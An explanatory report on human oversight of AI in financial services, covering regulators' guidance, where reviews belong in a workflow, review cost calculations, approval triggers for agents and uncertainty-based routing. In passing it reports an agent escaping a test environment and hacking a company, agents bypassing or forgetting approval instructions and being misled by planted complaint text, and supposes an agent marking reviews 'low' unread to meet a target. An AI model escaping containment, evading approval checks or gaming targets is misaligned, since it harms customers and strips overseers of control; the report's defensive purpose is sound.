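Staff need to be able to assess the system's outputs and understand its capabilities and limits. Their ability to do so depends partly on how the firm designs the system. The FSB suggested that a system might show confidence scores or ask for a person's input in particular situations. For the supplier rating, a simpler aid would be a page reference beside each finding in the summary. The analyst could then quickly check that each finding was accurate, although the references would not reveal the finding that the model had left out.

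An analyst has authority if the insurer lets them change a risk rating from "low" to "medium" without having to persuade the procurement manager who wants to renew the contract. If procurement can simply change the rating back, the analyst can only comment on it.

Incentive is the condition firms can most easily overlook. If the insurer judges analysts by the number of ratings they complete, an analyst who spends twenty minutes finding page 61 will look less productive than a colleague who approves the summary in two minutes. The FSB recommended performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions. Such measures are hard to design because a firm can rarely tell at the time whether an approval was right.

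The draft also advised firms to record when people override the AI, look for patterns and use them to improve both the system and the oversight. For agents, it suggested investigating two patterns. A person who always approves the agent's recommendations unchanged may be rubber-stamping them, and certain kinds of override may indicate that the agent is pervasively misaligned with what the firm wants. Neither pattern proves a fault on its own. A later section explains how to interpret override figures.

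The draft also recommends that firms have staff who did not design or develop a system monitor it after launch, record who is responsible at each stage, and train those people for the stage they handle. A firm that buys a system should ask how far the supplier has designed it for effective human oversight. For agents that carry out financial transactions, the FSB proposed requiring human approval or dual authorisation above a certain value and limiting the agent's direct access to payment systems. The firm and its people remain ultimately accountable even if machines do most of the active monitoring.

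The FSB called its practices a menu and did not intend them as an international standard, so they are not binding. In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), Skadden still expects them to influence supervisors because they consolidate expectations that major regulators were already developing. An examiner could reasonably use the three conditions as questions during a visit. The draft sets no numerical targets, such as a minimum time per file or an acceptable catch rate.

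### What changed between June and October

The FSB toughened its recommendations on agents in its final text of 15 October 2026, citing feedback on the draft, firms' growing interest in agents and the distinct risks involved. CNA also reports that a series of incidents had heightened policymakers' concerns, including one in July in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

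| Subject | June draft | October text |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk uses | Match oversight to materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability. | More intensive human oversight will be critical. |
| Approval of agents' actions | Define which actions need human approval, such as high-risk steps or steps outside the agent's original scope. | Set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. |
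| Agents compared with staff | Adapt human resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". | Recognise that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. |

According to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), the final version keeps the five factors in the first row. On approval, it differs from the draft only in emphasis, since the draft already called for human checkpoints.

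Dropping the term "synthetic employees" is a bigger change for reviewers. A manager who asks an employee to clear 40 overdue supplier reviews by Friday can assume the employee knows that marking them all "low" unread doesn't count. An agent with a target of 40 completed reviews might mark them that way. A reviewer who expects the mistakes a junior colleague makes could check the spelling, the arithmetic and the hardest cases, but not whether the agent opened the reports.

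According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the final text also warns that an agent's actions and capabilities can change over time, especially if it gains new tools or receives new prompts. If an insurer set an agent's approval points based on tests in March, then connected the agent to the contracts system in May, it would need to review those approval points.

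### The Mills Review's spectrum of autonomy

The Mills review classifies systems by the job left for the person, whereas IOSCO's four levels depend mainly on whether an output can take effect without approval. The review's spectrum, published in July 2026, has five roles that the person moves through as the AI does more. The examples below are from retail finance.

| Person's role | How the work divides | Example | Main risks |
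|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The AI supports a defined task on demand. | It summarises a product's terms. | Inaccurate output and misplaced reliance |
| Collaborator | The person and the AI plan and act together. | It compares savings products as the person refines the request. | Over-reliance and influence that resembles advice |
| Consultant | The AI leads and the person gives guidance. | It builds a plan for switching products and asks for preferences. | The same risks, with weak challenge from the person |
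| Approver | The AI prepares or starts actions and the person authorises key steps. | It prepares a transfer for approval. | Badly chosen permissions and safeguards |
| Observer | The AI acts continuously within limits and the person monitors the results. | It carries out approved actions and logs them. | Unclear consent, accountability and redress |

Mills expects few parts of financial services to become entirely autonomous. The spectrum helps a firm notice when a reviewer's job has changed but the procedure has not. If the insurer's analyst once wrote ratings with a model's help and now signs off finished ones, the analyst has gone from operator to approver, and training on how to write a good rating would no longer be enough.

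The review treats human oversight as important but "not a simple safeguard". A reviewer can add judgement and accountability, but the protection weakens if the reviewer has too many cases, lacks the right information or trusts the output too readily. Mills therefore wants firms to decide where they require approval, what the reviewer sees and how they record challenges, based on how risky the activity is and whether the action can be reversed.

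Mills made seven recommendations to the FCA but could not set its policy. The FCA has since begun to build six of them into its work, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

### The FCA's examples of good and poor practice

The FCA published examples of good practice and areas for improvement on 19 October 2026 as part of its response to the review. They draw on its supervision, its contact with the industry and the tests that firms run through its AI Lab. The publication contains no new rules, but firms must still apply the existing ones, including the Consumer Duty, which makes them responsible for the outcomes their retail customers receive.

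The FCA's examples of good practice include trained oversight staff, continuing monitoring and clear routes for escalating problems. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, which summarises the FCA's publication, human oversight should be meaningful and not a box-ticking exercise. Senior managers should take reasonable steps to understand and reduce the AI risks in their own areas, and seek expert help where they need it.

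In the examples of poor practice, some firms launched AI tools before deciding who governed them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate issues or challenge decisions, and adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability. Other firms had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving a proposed use. In such a firm, a careful analyst could notice that the model kept missing findings about leavers' access and correct each summary by hand, but have no one to report the problem to. The Paypers adds that some firms did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed.

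According to Legal 500, the FCA has also confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. A harmful output that a reviewer stops at the last moment may count as a near miss, though many firms would currently record it only as a routine correction.

Lawyers disagree about how much the publication helps. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) takes it as a strong sign that AI is becoming a higher supervisory priority, and advises firms to be ready to explain who oversees each model from day to day and who is ultimately accountable for its use. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, an opinion article in Investment Week, objects that the findings reveal little about what the regulator expects. Both readings are fair. The publication is clear that late governance is a failing, but it gives no general limit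 on how many files an analyst may review in a day, and the FCA expects firms to apply the material proportionately.

### Approving outputs or answering for the whole process

Officials differ on how far a firm should rely on people to approve individual AI outputs. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* reports that Bank of England and FSB executives consider such approval inadequate and want firms to answer for the whole process, as they would have before generative AI.

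One reason to take this view is that an approver cannot see a model's omission rate and, when tired or hurried, may miss the omission in front of them. The approval also gives the firm someone junior to blame. A chief risk officer who answers for the whole process has a reason to improve the model, the data and the analysts' workload together.

Human review can also be expensive. In the Business Times article, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of an AI customer-service agent in banking, compared with 20% to 25% for the model's processing. Halving the oversight would therefore cut those costs by more than a third. Pan warns that the figures will differ elsewhere, and his company has a commercial interest in automation. Still, a firm that pays for approvals on every case has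 less to spend on testing.

Jonathan Hall, an outgoing external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, argued in a speech in November 2026 that people have always delegated work to agents whose aims might differ from their own. He stressed governance, transparency and accountability, and did not call for new regulation.

One reason for checks at set points is that some harm can't be undone. A process can perform well on average and still send a customer's savings to a fraudster. Accountability afterwards may bring compensation, but a person who stops the transfer prevents the loss. Testing will also miss some failures because they are new. The FSB warns that agents may interpret goals in unexpected ways, which is a good reason to make an agent stop and ask before a high-risk step.

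Process accountability also depends on information that many firms lack. In the 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, firms were more likely to have controls on data risks before deployment than ongoing monitoring and review. For highly material third-party systems, 81% relied on vendor assurances and contracts, according to Legal 500. A senior manager can accept responsibility for a process built around such a system without knowing how well the system works.

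The European Banking Authority (EBA), which develops common rules and supervisory practice for EU banks, takes a position between the two. It has called for human checks throughout an AI process, not only at the end. Errors can accumulate across steps. If an agent takes 15 steps to produce a supplier rating and gets each step right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, only about 86% of its ratings will be free of error. A person who sees only the finished rating has to find the other 14% without knowing which step failed.

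The industry's reply to the FSB draft was mostly about how much detail supervisors should prescribe. The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents large financial firms, broadly agreed with the FSB's account of AI's benefits and risks. It asked the FSB to keep the final report principles-based, proportionate and neutral between technologies, and argued that the practices and case studies should not become prescriptive requirements. A fixed list of mandatory approvals could produce the nominal oversight that the FSB criticised, with firms adding a button for each item. But broad principles do not resolve Rundle's complaint that firms cannot tell what is enough. Some participants in the Bank of England's roundtables suggested a compromise in which supervisors share examples of good and bad practice without writing new rules, as the FCA's publication does.

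Both sides agree that the firm is responsible whatever the machine did, and that a signature does not prove a review took place. Mills combines the two positions, expecting assurance to shift towards the whole system while still asking firms to decide where a person must approve an action. Pan would also keep human judgement for a rejected loan or a large transfer to a new counterparty, provided the bank can explain which risk the checkpoint controls.

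Officials who favour set checks and those who favour process accountability disagree about cases where the evidence about the process is good. Suppose the insurer improves its model until it omits only 1% of serious findings, and the chief risk officer proposes that analysts stop approving ratings and instead recheck a sample each quarter. Both groups could probably accept that for a stationery supplier. For the payroll firm, which holds policyholders' bank details, an official who favours set checks would want an analyst to open the audit report before the contract renews. An official who favours process accountability might ask whether the analyst would find the 1% that the model omits, and whether the same hours would prevent more harm if spent on testing the model.

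## Choosing where in a workflow the review goes

An hour that an analyst spends checking one output is not available for another, so a firm that uses AI in many places has to choose where its people look. It can make the choice in four steps:

1. Map each AI output to what it changes.
2. Mark the reviews that the law requires, and when each must happen.
3. Grade the other outputs by materiality, by how hard an error would be to reverse and by how soon it would show itself.
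4. Place each review before the first step that is hard to undo.

For a review that no law requires, a short calculation then helps to show whether it is worth its cost.

### Mapping each output to what it changes

A hypothetical consumer lender receives 10,000 complaints a year and uses a language model to handle them. The model produces five outputs in the process, although the lender's managers describe its job as drafting complaint decisions. Errors in these outputs cause different kinds of damage.

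| AI output | What it changes | Undoing an error | How an error comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files a message as a complaint or an ordinary query | Whether the lender opens a case | Easy, if anyone notices | The customer writes again, or nobody finds out |
| Extracts dates, payments and charges from the account | The facts that later steps use | Easy until the decision goes out | Someone compares them with the account |
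| Proposes to uphold or reject, and an amount | What the customer receives | Hard once the customer has the letter | The customer disputes it |
| Drafts the letter | What the customer understands about the decision and how to appeal | Hard once the customer has the letter | The customer asks about it |
| Assigns a cause to the complaint | Management's figures on what goes wrong | Possible, but managers may already have acted | An audit, perhaps months later |

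The first output is easy to leave off the map because an error there produces no visible result. If the model classifies a complaint as a query, the lender opens no case and drafts no decision, so nothing reaches a reviewer.

The workflow map should also include intermediate outputs, even when a person makes the final decision. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a federal system is in scope if it makes or supports decisions at any point in the process, including where an officer makes the final one.

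### Marking the reviews that law fixes

For each output, the lender next checks whether a law requires a person to take part, and when. Rejecting a complaint about a repossessed car, for example, could affect the customer seriously enough to count as a significant decision. In the UK, meaningful human involvement has to come before the decision takes effect.

A person can also act in time but at the wrong step. In October 2026 the ICO called for evidence on AI agents and set out what it currently expects of firms that use them. The Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) explains that firms must consider the rules across the whole workflow, and that a person who steps in at only one stage of an otherwise automated process may not be meaningfully involved. For example, an employee who only confirms the dates the model extracted has not taken part in the decision to reject.

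The lender can't drop a legally required review, even if it costs too much. It may still have a choice of method, since UK law usually lets it automate the decision if it provides the required safeguards.

### Grading the remaining outputs

The FSB's June draft distinguishes materiality from risk. An AI use is material if the firm's viability, critical operations or legal duties depend on it. Its risk comes from attributes that could cause harm, such as autonomy or access to data. A use can be risky without being material. The FSB gives the example of an agent that performs a minor task but can access a large amount of sensitive data. A firm that graded only the importance of the task would give that agent too little attention.

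Singapore's MAS issued its final AI guidelines on 7 October 2026. Basic policies are enough where poor performance is unlikely to do material harm, such as in proofreading emails or summarising internal meeting notes, but credit decisions and insurance underwriting need stricter controls, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. For cases in between, the law firm Hogan Lovells lists three factors from the MAS proposals: the impact of a failure, the complexity of the AI and how far the firm relies on it. The guidelines take effect in two phases, in October 2027 and October 2028, and MAS plans to consult on further guidance for AI agents in 2027, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*.

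These examples describe uses of tools, and the same tool can have several uses. For example, a summary of meeting notes is low-stakes until someone pastes it into a board paper.

Canada's government grades decisions by reversibility and lets the grade determine whether a person must decide. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets four levels of impact:

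| Level | Typical impact | Human role before the June 2025 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | The system may decide without direct human involvement. |
| II | Likely reversible and short-term | The same as Level I |
| III | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | The process must include specific points for human intervention, and a person must make the final decision. |
| IV | Irreversible and perpetual | The same as Level III |

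The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025, mainly to improve transparency, senior accountability and testing, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which departments use to find a system's level, still takes duration and reversibility into account.

Frameworks include less guidance on how soon someone would notice an error. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's digital industry agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is one of the more detailed guides to overseeing agents. Its risk factors include reversibility but not the time it takes to discover a mistake. The longer a mistake goes unnoticed, the more often it repeats. If the lender's model misreads a fee rule that affects one complaint in ten, it makes about 20 wrong decisions in a week, and about 1,000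 if nobody notices until an annual audit.

IMDA also describes how Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, scored each type of internal IT request before giving requests to an agent. It considered how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent now handles 60% of requests, such as password resets and access requests, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection of them biweekly. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

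Dayos treated access requests as fully reversible, which is debatable. An administrator can withdraw access to a payroll file, but an employee who has read the file still knows the salaries. The person who made the request also confirms the result, and someone who receives too much access has little reason to object.

Grades also go out of date. The FSB notes that firms often start with AI in non-critical work and extend it as they gain confidence, so they need to reassess each use regularly and before extending it.

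### Placing the review before the first step that is hard to undo

For most of the lender's complaints, sending the letter is the step that is hard to undo. A reviewer can correct a mistake in the draft in a few minutes, but once the letter is sent, the customer may accept too little money or give up. The main review should therefore happen after the letter is drafted and before it is sent. Complaints that the model misfiles as queries never reach that review, so the lender needs a separate check for them, perhaps by reading a weekly sample of the messages filed as queries.

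Paying money and signing a contract are steps of this kind. In the supplier example, reviewing the board paper would be too late because procurement has already renewed the contract. Disclosing information is another such step, since it can't be taken back once an outsider has read it. Excluding someone from a process can be just as final. X0PA, a recruitment software company in IMDA's case studies, keeps human checkpoints at both shortlisting and final selection. A recruiter who joined only at final selection would never see the candidates the agent had left off the shortlist.

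Sometimes a firm can move the review to a step where one check covers many outcomes. Skadden summarises an FSB case study of a large bank whose agents monitor more than 80 million signals a day for signs of fraud. No team could review every signal, so the agents propose new detection rules and people review them before the bank adopts them. The system now drives 75% of the bank's card fraud rules, and the bank reports that it helped to cut fraud losses by more than 20% in a year. The figures don't show how much the human review contributed. A mistaken approval would affect every transaction the rule covers, so each rule deserves far more review time than a single alert.

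### Early, late and repeated review

An early review can stop an error before later steps build on it. In IMDA's example, an agent invents an inventory figure, which leads to orders for far too much or too little stock in later steps. Mistakes are also easier to find early, because checking ten extracted numbers against an account takes less effort than finding the same mistakes in a finished argument.

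Skadden's summary also describes a midsize bank that used generative AI to write the narrative for credit proposals, which cut the time to draft a preliminary proposal from over a day to 15 minutes. But the tool extracted financial data with about 80% accuracy. If a proposal contained ten extracted figures and the errors were independent, all ten would be right in about 11% of proposals. Checking the figures before the model writes the narrative would prevent it from relying on wrong numbers.

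However, an early reviewer cannot catch mistakes that the model makes later. The lender's model might extract every date correctly, then apply the wrong policy or write a letter that contradicts the decision. A late review covers all of these steps, but it takes longer because the reviewer has to work back from a fluent letter to the account. The reviewer may end up checking only whether the letter makes sense.

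Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC, uses an AI system to draft memos on where customers' wealth came from. The system reads tax submissions, company reports and property documents. According to IMDA, people review the work after the system has assessed the financial documents and again when the memo is complete. The first review can concentrate on the figures and the second on whether they explain the customer's wealth. Two reviews add less if both reviewers read the same finished memo, especially if each assumes that the other checked the sources.

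### Whether an optional review pays

If no law requires a review, the lender can compare its expected losses with and without one. Let *p* be the probability that an output is wrong and *L* the loss from a wrong outcome. Without a review, the expected loss per case is *p·L*.

With a review, there are three costs to add up. If the reviewer has a catch rate of *d*, the errors that remain cost *p·(1 − d)·L* per case. If the false correction rate is *f*, the reviewer also makes some correct outputs wrong, which costs *(1 − p)·f·L*. Finally, the review itself costs *c*. Subtracting all three from *p·L* gives the gain from each review:

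*p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·L − c*

The review pays when this is above zero, or in other words when:

*p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·L > c*

Suppose 4% of the lender's 10,000 draft decisions are wrong and a wrong decision costs £600 on average, counting both the customer's loss and the lender's. Reviewers catch 60% of the errors and introduce errors into 0.5% of the correct drafts. Each review takes 15 minutes and costs £9, at £36 an hour.

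| | Per case | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Loss avoided by catching 240 errors | £14.40 | £144,000 |
| Loss from 48 false corrections | −£2.88 | −£28,800 |
| Reviewers' time | −£9.00 | −£90,000 |
| Net gain | £2.52 | £25,200 |

The number of wrong decisions falls from 400 to 208, but the review would gain nothing if the catch rate were 49.5% instead of 60%. The lender therefore needs to measure the catch rate before relying on this result.

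The break-even error probability is *(c + f·L) ÷ (d·L + f·L)*, which here is £12 ÷ £363, or 3.3%. If a better model made errors in only 3% of cases, each review would lose £1.11. The lender might then stop reviewing every draft, even though 300 customers a year would receive a wrong decision.

The same figure is useful for deciding whether to add a second review. After the first review, 2.08% of decisions are still wrong, which is below the break-even point. A second identical review would lose about £4.45 a case even if it caught 60% of the remaining errors. It would probably catch fewer, because the first reviewer has already found the easier ones.

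The FSB draft suggests that firms using agents set performance-based triggers for switching between forms of oversight. The lender could check a sample while the error rate is below 3.3% and return to full review if the rate rises above that.

### What the calculation leaves out

A customer may have a right to human involvement whether or not it saves money. The formula has no term for that right, or for the value to a customer of having a person consider their case. The lender therefore marks the legally required reviews first and applies the formula only to the others.

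An average can also hide large differences in harm. The £600 could come from 9,500 complaints in which an error costs £300 and 500 in which it costs £6,300. If the other figures are the same for both groups, reviewing a small complaint loses £3.24 and reviewing a large one gains £111.96. Reviewing only the 500 large complaints would gain about £56,000 a year, more than twice as much as reviewing all 10,000. (The next section covers a separate method, routing cases by how likely the AI is to be wrong.) But a lender that ranks complaints by amount alone would tend to give wealthier customers more protection, even though a loss of £300 may hurt a customer with no savings more than £6,300 hurts a wealthy one.

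Rare disasters are hard to include because their rate is hard to estimate from past results. For example, a letter sent to a customer's old address might show a violent former partner where the customer now lives. If the lender has made 10,000 decisions without a disaster, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If one disaster would cost £1 million, the expected loss could be as high as £300 a case, far more than the £2.52 on which the result depends.

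Finally, the formula gives an average and does not show how errors cluster. The 400 wrong decisions might all come from one rule that the model applies incorrectly. A reviewer who knows the rule could catch nearly all of them, while one who makes the same mistake would catch none. The catch rate might still average 60% over many years, but in a bad year the lender would send all 400. When errors cluster like this, testing the model on the rule before launch is likely to do more good than reviewing the letters one by one.

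### What happens when the queue fills

The lender receives 40 complaints on each of 250 working days. Two reviewers take 20 each, which takes each of them five hours at 15 minutes a case. If the volume doubles and the lender hires nobody, 80 drafts will arrive each day. If the reviewers still spend 15 minutes on each case, they will have a backlog of 800 drafts after four weeks. To keep up in the same five hours, they would have to finish each draft in seven and a half minutes.

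Suppose the reviewers keep up, but their catch rate falls from 60% to 30%. The model now makes 800 errors a year and they catch 240, the same number as before. Even if the false correction rate stays the same, customers receive 656 wrong decisions, more than three times the previous 208. The cost of a review has halved to £4.50, but each review now loses 18p. Management may see only that the same two people are handling twice the work on time.

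This pressure makes reviewers more likely to approve a draft, because disagreeing takes far longer than agreeing, as it did for the clerk with 200 loan refusals a day. A reviewer who is behind can save the most time by no longer looking for reasons to disagree. IMDA warns of this fatigue and advises firms to track how long reviews take, since shorter times may mean that reviewers have stopped examining what they approve.

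Averages also understate the problem, because complaints surge when something goes wrong. If the lender wrongly charges thousands of customers a new fee, the queue may double in a week. The model will also not have handled this problem before, so it may make more errors just when reviewers have less time to find them.

Before launch, the lender can decide how many cases a reviewer may handle in a day and what happens to the rest. Drafts above the limit can wait, or the lender can choose to send some unreviewed where the law allows it. If it has to choose which drafts to review, it should compare the loss that each 15 minutes of review avoids. In the example of uneven harm, that is about £121 for a large complaint and less than £6 for a small one. The FSB includes the feasibility of human oversight among the factors that affect an AI use's risk, so the lender should treat a use as riskier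 if it can't staff the review properly.

### Approval triggers for agents

An agent can take many steps on a single case, and reviewers could not keep up if they had to approve each one. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the same limit shaped the FSB's draft. Firms can instead set triggers, which are conditions under which the agent must stop and wait for a person.

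IMDA recommends approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions and when an agent behaves unusually, for example by choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. It also suggests letting users set limits of their own, such as a maximum purchase. If the lender replaced its drafting model with an agent that could pay compensation, its triggers might look like this:

| Trigger | The agent stops when | How the trigger could fail |
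|---|---|---|
| Value | Compensation exceeds £500. | The agent makes two payments of £450. |
| Irreversibility | It is about to send a letter, pay money or delete a record. | The lender has wrongly classed a step as reversible. |
| Scope | It tries to use data or a tool unrelated to the complaint. | The lender set the original scope too widely. |
| Unusual behaviour | Compensation is more than twice the median for similar complaints. | An error in every case has raised the median. |

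The lender can fix the first weakness by applying the limit to the total paid to a customer over, say, 90 days. The other weaknesses are reasons to use several triggers together.

If too many actions trigger a review, the queue fills up again. The Chinese technology company Tencent tries to balance review against interruptions in its coding agent, CodeBuddy. By default, the agent can read files without asking. It needs approval to edit them, but one approval lasts for the session. Permission to run a particular command can be permanent for a project, but the agent must ask again if a later command of the same type looks suspicious. Lasting permissions mean fewer interruptions, but the user then relies on the software to detect the dangerous exceptions.

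For the largest payments, a firm may require two people to approve (dual authorisation). If each catches 60% of errors and they work independently, together they catch 84%. They are not independent if the second person can see that the first has approved, or if both rely on the agent's summary. The lender could give them different tasks, with one checking the account to confirm that the customer is owed the money and the other checking the amount and the payee's bank details.

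A trigger is weak if it exists only in the agent's instructions. The lender could tell the agent to ask for approval before paying more than £500, but the agent interprets that instruction along with everything else it reads, including complaints that might contain text written to mislead it. IMDA warns that agents may bypass or "forget" such instructions and advises firms to enforce approval through the surrounding system where possible. The Legal 500 reports that the ICO has made enquiries with some leading AI developers after allegations that agents had bypassed protections and accessed external systems.

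With an external control, the lender's payment system would refuse any payment above the limit unless it came with an approval that the agent could not create. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company in IMDA's case studies, does something similar for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director caps the total transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware then checks each action against the director's limits and blocks anything outside them, whatever the agent's reasoning. The cap limits the size of a loss, but could not by itself detect a payment to the wrong employee if the total stayed within the cap.

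The control also has to work when nobody is available to approve. IMDA advises firms to deny an action by default if the approver is unreachable or no approval policy covers it. It also advises them to test the restrictions before launch by attempting forbidden actions. At the lender, a £2,000 payment would then wait while the approver was on holiday. The customer would suffer from the delay, so the lender should also name a deputy.

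## Sending individual cases to a reviewer when the AI is likely to be wrong

The lender can also use routing by uncertainty to choose which of its 10,000 complaint drafts to review. In this method, software estimates the chance that each output is wrong. Outputs above a threshold go to a person, and the others take effect without review.

### Three bands of complaints

Suppose experts establish which of last year's drafts were wrong, and the lender sorts the drafts by score into three bands. As before, reviewers catch 60% of errors and wrongly change 0.5% of correct drafts, a review costs £9, and a wrong decision costs £600.

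| Band | Drafts | Error rate | Wrong drafts | Errors reviewers catch | False corrections | Cost of reviewers' time | Net gain from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 2,000 | 15% | 300 | 180 | 8.5 | £18,000 | £84,900 |
| Middle | 3,000 | 2.5% | 75 | 45 | 14.6 | £27,000 | −£8,775 |
| Low risk | 5,000 | 0.5% | 25 | 15 | 24.9 | £45,000 | −£50,925 |
| All | 10,000 | 4% | 400 | 240 | 48 | £90,000 | £25,200 |

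Reviewing only the high-risk band costs £18,000 instead of £90,000 and catches 180 errors instead of 240. The net gain more than triples, because the error rates in the other two bands are below the 3.3% at which a review breaks even.

In the low-risk band, review would do more harm than good even if it were free, because reviewers would fix 15 wrong drafts and introduce errors into about 25 right ones. This assumes that the false correction rate is the same in every band. The rate may well be lower for simple complaints, where reviewers have less reason to change anything.

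### Who bears the 60 extra errors

The 60 errors that only full review would catch affect customers whose complaints the software placed in the middle band (45 errors) or the low-risk band (15). The lender saves £72,000 in reviewers' time. If the wrong decisions are mostly rejections or underpayments, customers bear most of the errors' £36,000 cost.

If £400 of the average £600 loss falls on the customer and the lender counts only its own £200 when it sets its threshold, the break-even error rate rises from 3.3% to 8.3%. The lender will therefore leave more customers' cases without a review.

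Spending some of the savings on longer reviews would let reviewers catch more errors in total. At 30 minutes a draft, reviewing the high-risk band would cost £36,000, and if the catch rate rose to 75%, reviewers would catch 225 errors. But that would help only customers in the high-risk band, not the 60 outside it. An easy way to ask for a human review would help those 60 more, provided the letter explains that no person has considered the complaint.

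A significant decision on a complaint that is not sent to a reviewer counts as solely automated, so a UK lender must provide the safeguards and an EU lender needs one of the exceptions in Article 22.

### Chow's reject rule

In 1970, C. K. Chow published the standard rule for setting the threshold. It assigns a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer and a penalty of *c* to a referral to a person, and refers a case when the probability of error is greater than *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through an example with two possible answers. If *c* is 0.2, the system answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answers "no" when it is below 0.2, and refers everything in between. The system doesn't have to distinguish a probability of 0.88 from one of 0.96, because both are above 0.8.

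For the lender, a review costs £9 and an error £600, so *c* is 1.5%. If reviewers always reached the right answer, that would be the threshold, and the middle band would go to them. The lender's actual threshold is 3.3% because its reviewers miss some errors and introduce others. Reviewing the middle band would save money only if they caught about 80% of errors, so 3,000 customers go without a review partly because the reviewers catch too few.

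Chow's rule also assumes that the probabilities are known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs poorly when estimates of these probabilities are far off. Fumera and colleagues proposed separate thresholds for different answers. The lender could set a lower threshold for review for drafts that reject a complaint than for drafts that uphold one, which also makes sense if a wrongful rejection does more harm.

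### Learning to defer

A case that is hard for the AI may be just as hard for the reviewer. A method called learning to defer accounts for this by training a model on the reviewer's answers as well as the correct ones. The model can either answer a case or refer it to the reviewer. Leaving aside the time and expense of review, it should refer a case when the reviewer's answer is more likely to be right than its own best answer.

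Suppose the lender's model has a 10% chance of error on a complicated interest calculation, while a reviewer working alone has a 15% chance. Chow's rule would send the case to the reviewer, which would probably make the result worse. On a complaint from a bereaved customer, the chance of error might be 8% for the model and 3% for the reviewer, so the case should go to the reviewer.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, developed a way to train a model to decide which cases to leave to an expert, aiming for the two together to do better than either alone. They tested it on image classification, offensive language and chest X-rays. Some of the experts in the tests were simulated, which made them more predictable than a complaints team. To use this method, the lender would need a record of its reviewers' answers on many cases with known outcomes,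 which would go out of date as staff left or gained experience.

### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods use past cases to limit how often a system misses the correct answer. Suppose the lender has 999 past complaints that the model did not train on, each with a known correct outcome: uphold, partly uphold or reject. The lender wants the system to miss the correct outcome at most 10% of the time.

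1. For each past complaint, the lender calculates how poorly the correct outcome fitted the model's prediction, for example as 1 minus the probability the model gave it.
2. It sorts the 999 results and takes the 900th smallest as a cut-off. With *n* past cases and a tolerated miss rate of *α*, the position is *(n + 1)(1 − α)*, rounded up.
3. For a new complaint, it makes the same calculation for all three outcomes and keeps those at or below the cut-off.
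4. If one outcome remains, the draft goes ahead. If several remain, or none, a person decides.

The set of remaining outcomes will contain the correct one at least 90% of the time on average, even if the model is poor. A poor model leaves more outcomes in each set, which sends more work to reviewers. The guarantee requires new complaints to be statistically similar to the past ones, so it can fail after products or customers change.

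The 90% is an average over all complaints, including those that a person decides. Suppose 600 of 1,000 new complaints have one remaining outcome and 400 have more. If the larger sets always contain the correct outcome, all 100 misses could be among the 600 drafts that nobody reviews, which is an error rate of 16.7%. To limit errors in unreviewed drafts, the lender has to calibrate for that rate directly. It could choose a threshold that keeps the error rate among past cases that would have skipped review, plus a margin for chance, below its limit.

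The guarantee also does not apply to each group of customers separately. A system could include the correct outcome for 95% of 800 customers and only 70% of another 200, and still reach 90% overall. The method also depends on the answers in the past cases. If those answers came from reviewers who missed 40% of the model's errors, the lender is guaranteed only agreement with its reviewers' answers, including the wrong ones.

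### Confidence signals for language models

A credit model usually produces a probability, but a language model produces text, so the lender needs another way to get a confidence score. Researchers often evaluate these scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

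The simplest signal is stated confidence, where the lender asks the model how sure it is, from 0 to 100. Another signal is token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. If "reject" had a probability of only 0.55 where the draft gives its decision, another outcome may have been almost as likely. Some suppliers don't give customers access to these probabilities.

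The lender can also run the model several times and see whether the answers agree. Comparing the exact words would be misleading, because two letters can give the same decision in different language. As *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains, token probabilities have a similar weakness, since they mix uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about meaning. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping answers with the same meaning and calculating

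*H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ*

where *pₖ* is the share of answers in group *k*. If four out of five drafts award £200 and one rejects the complaint, *H* is about 0.50. If all five award £200, it is 0.

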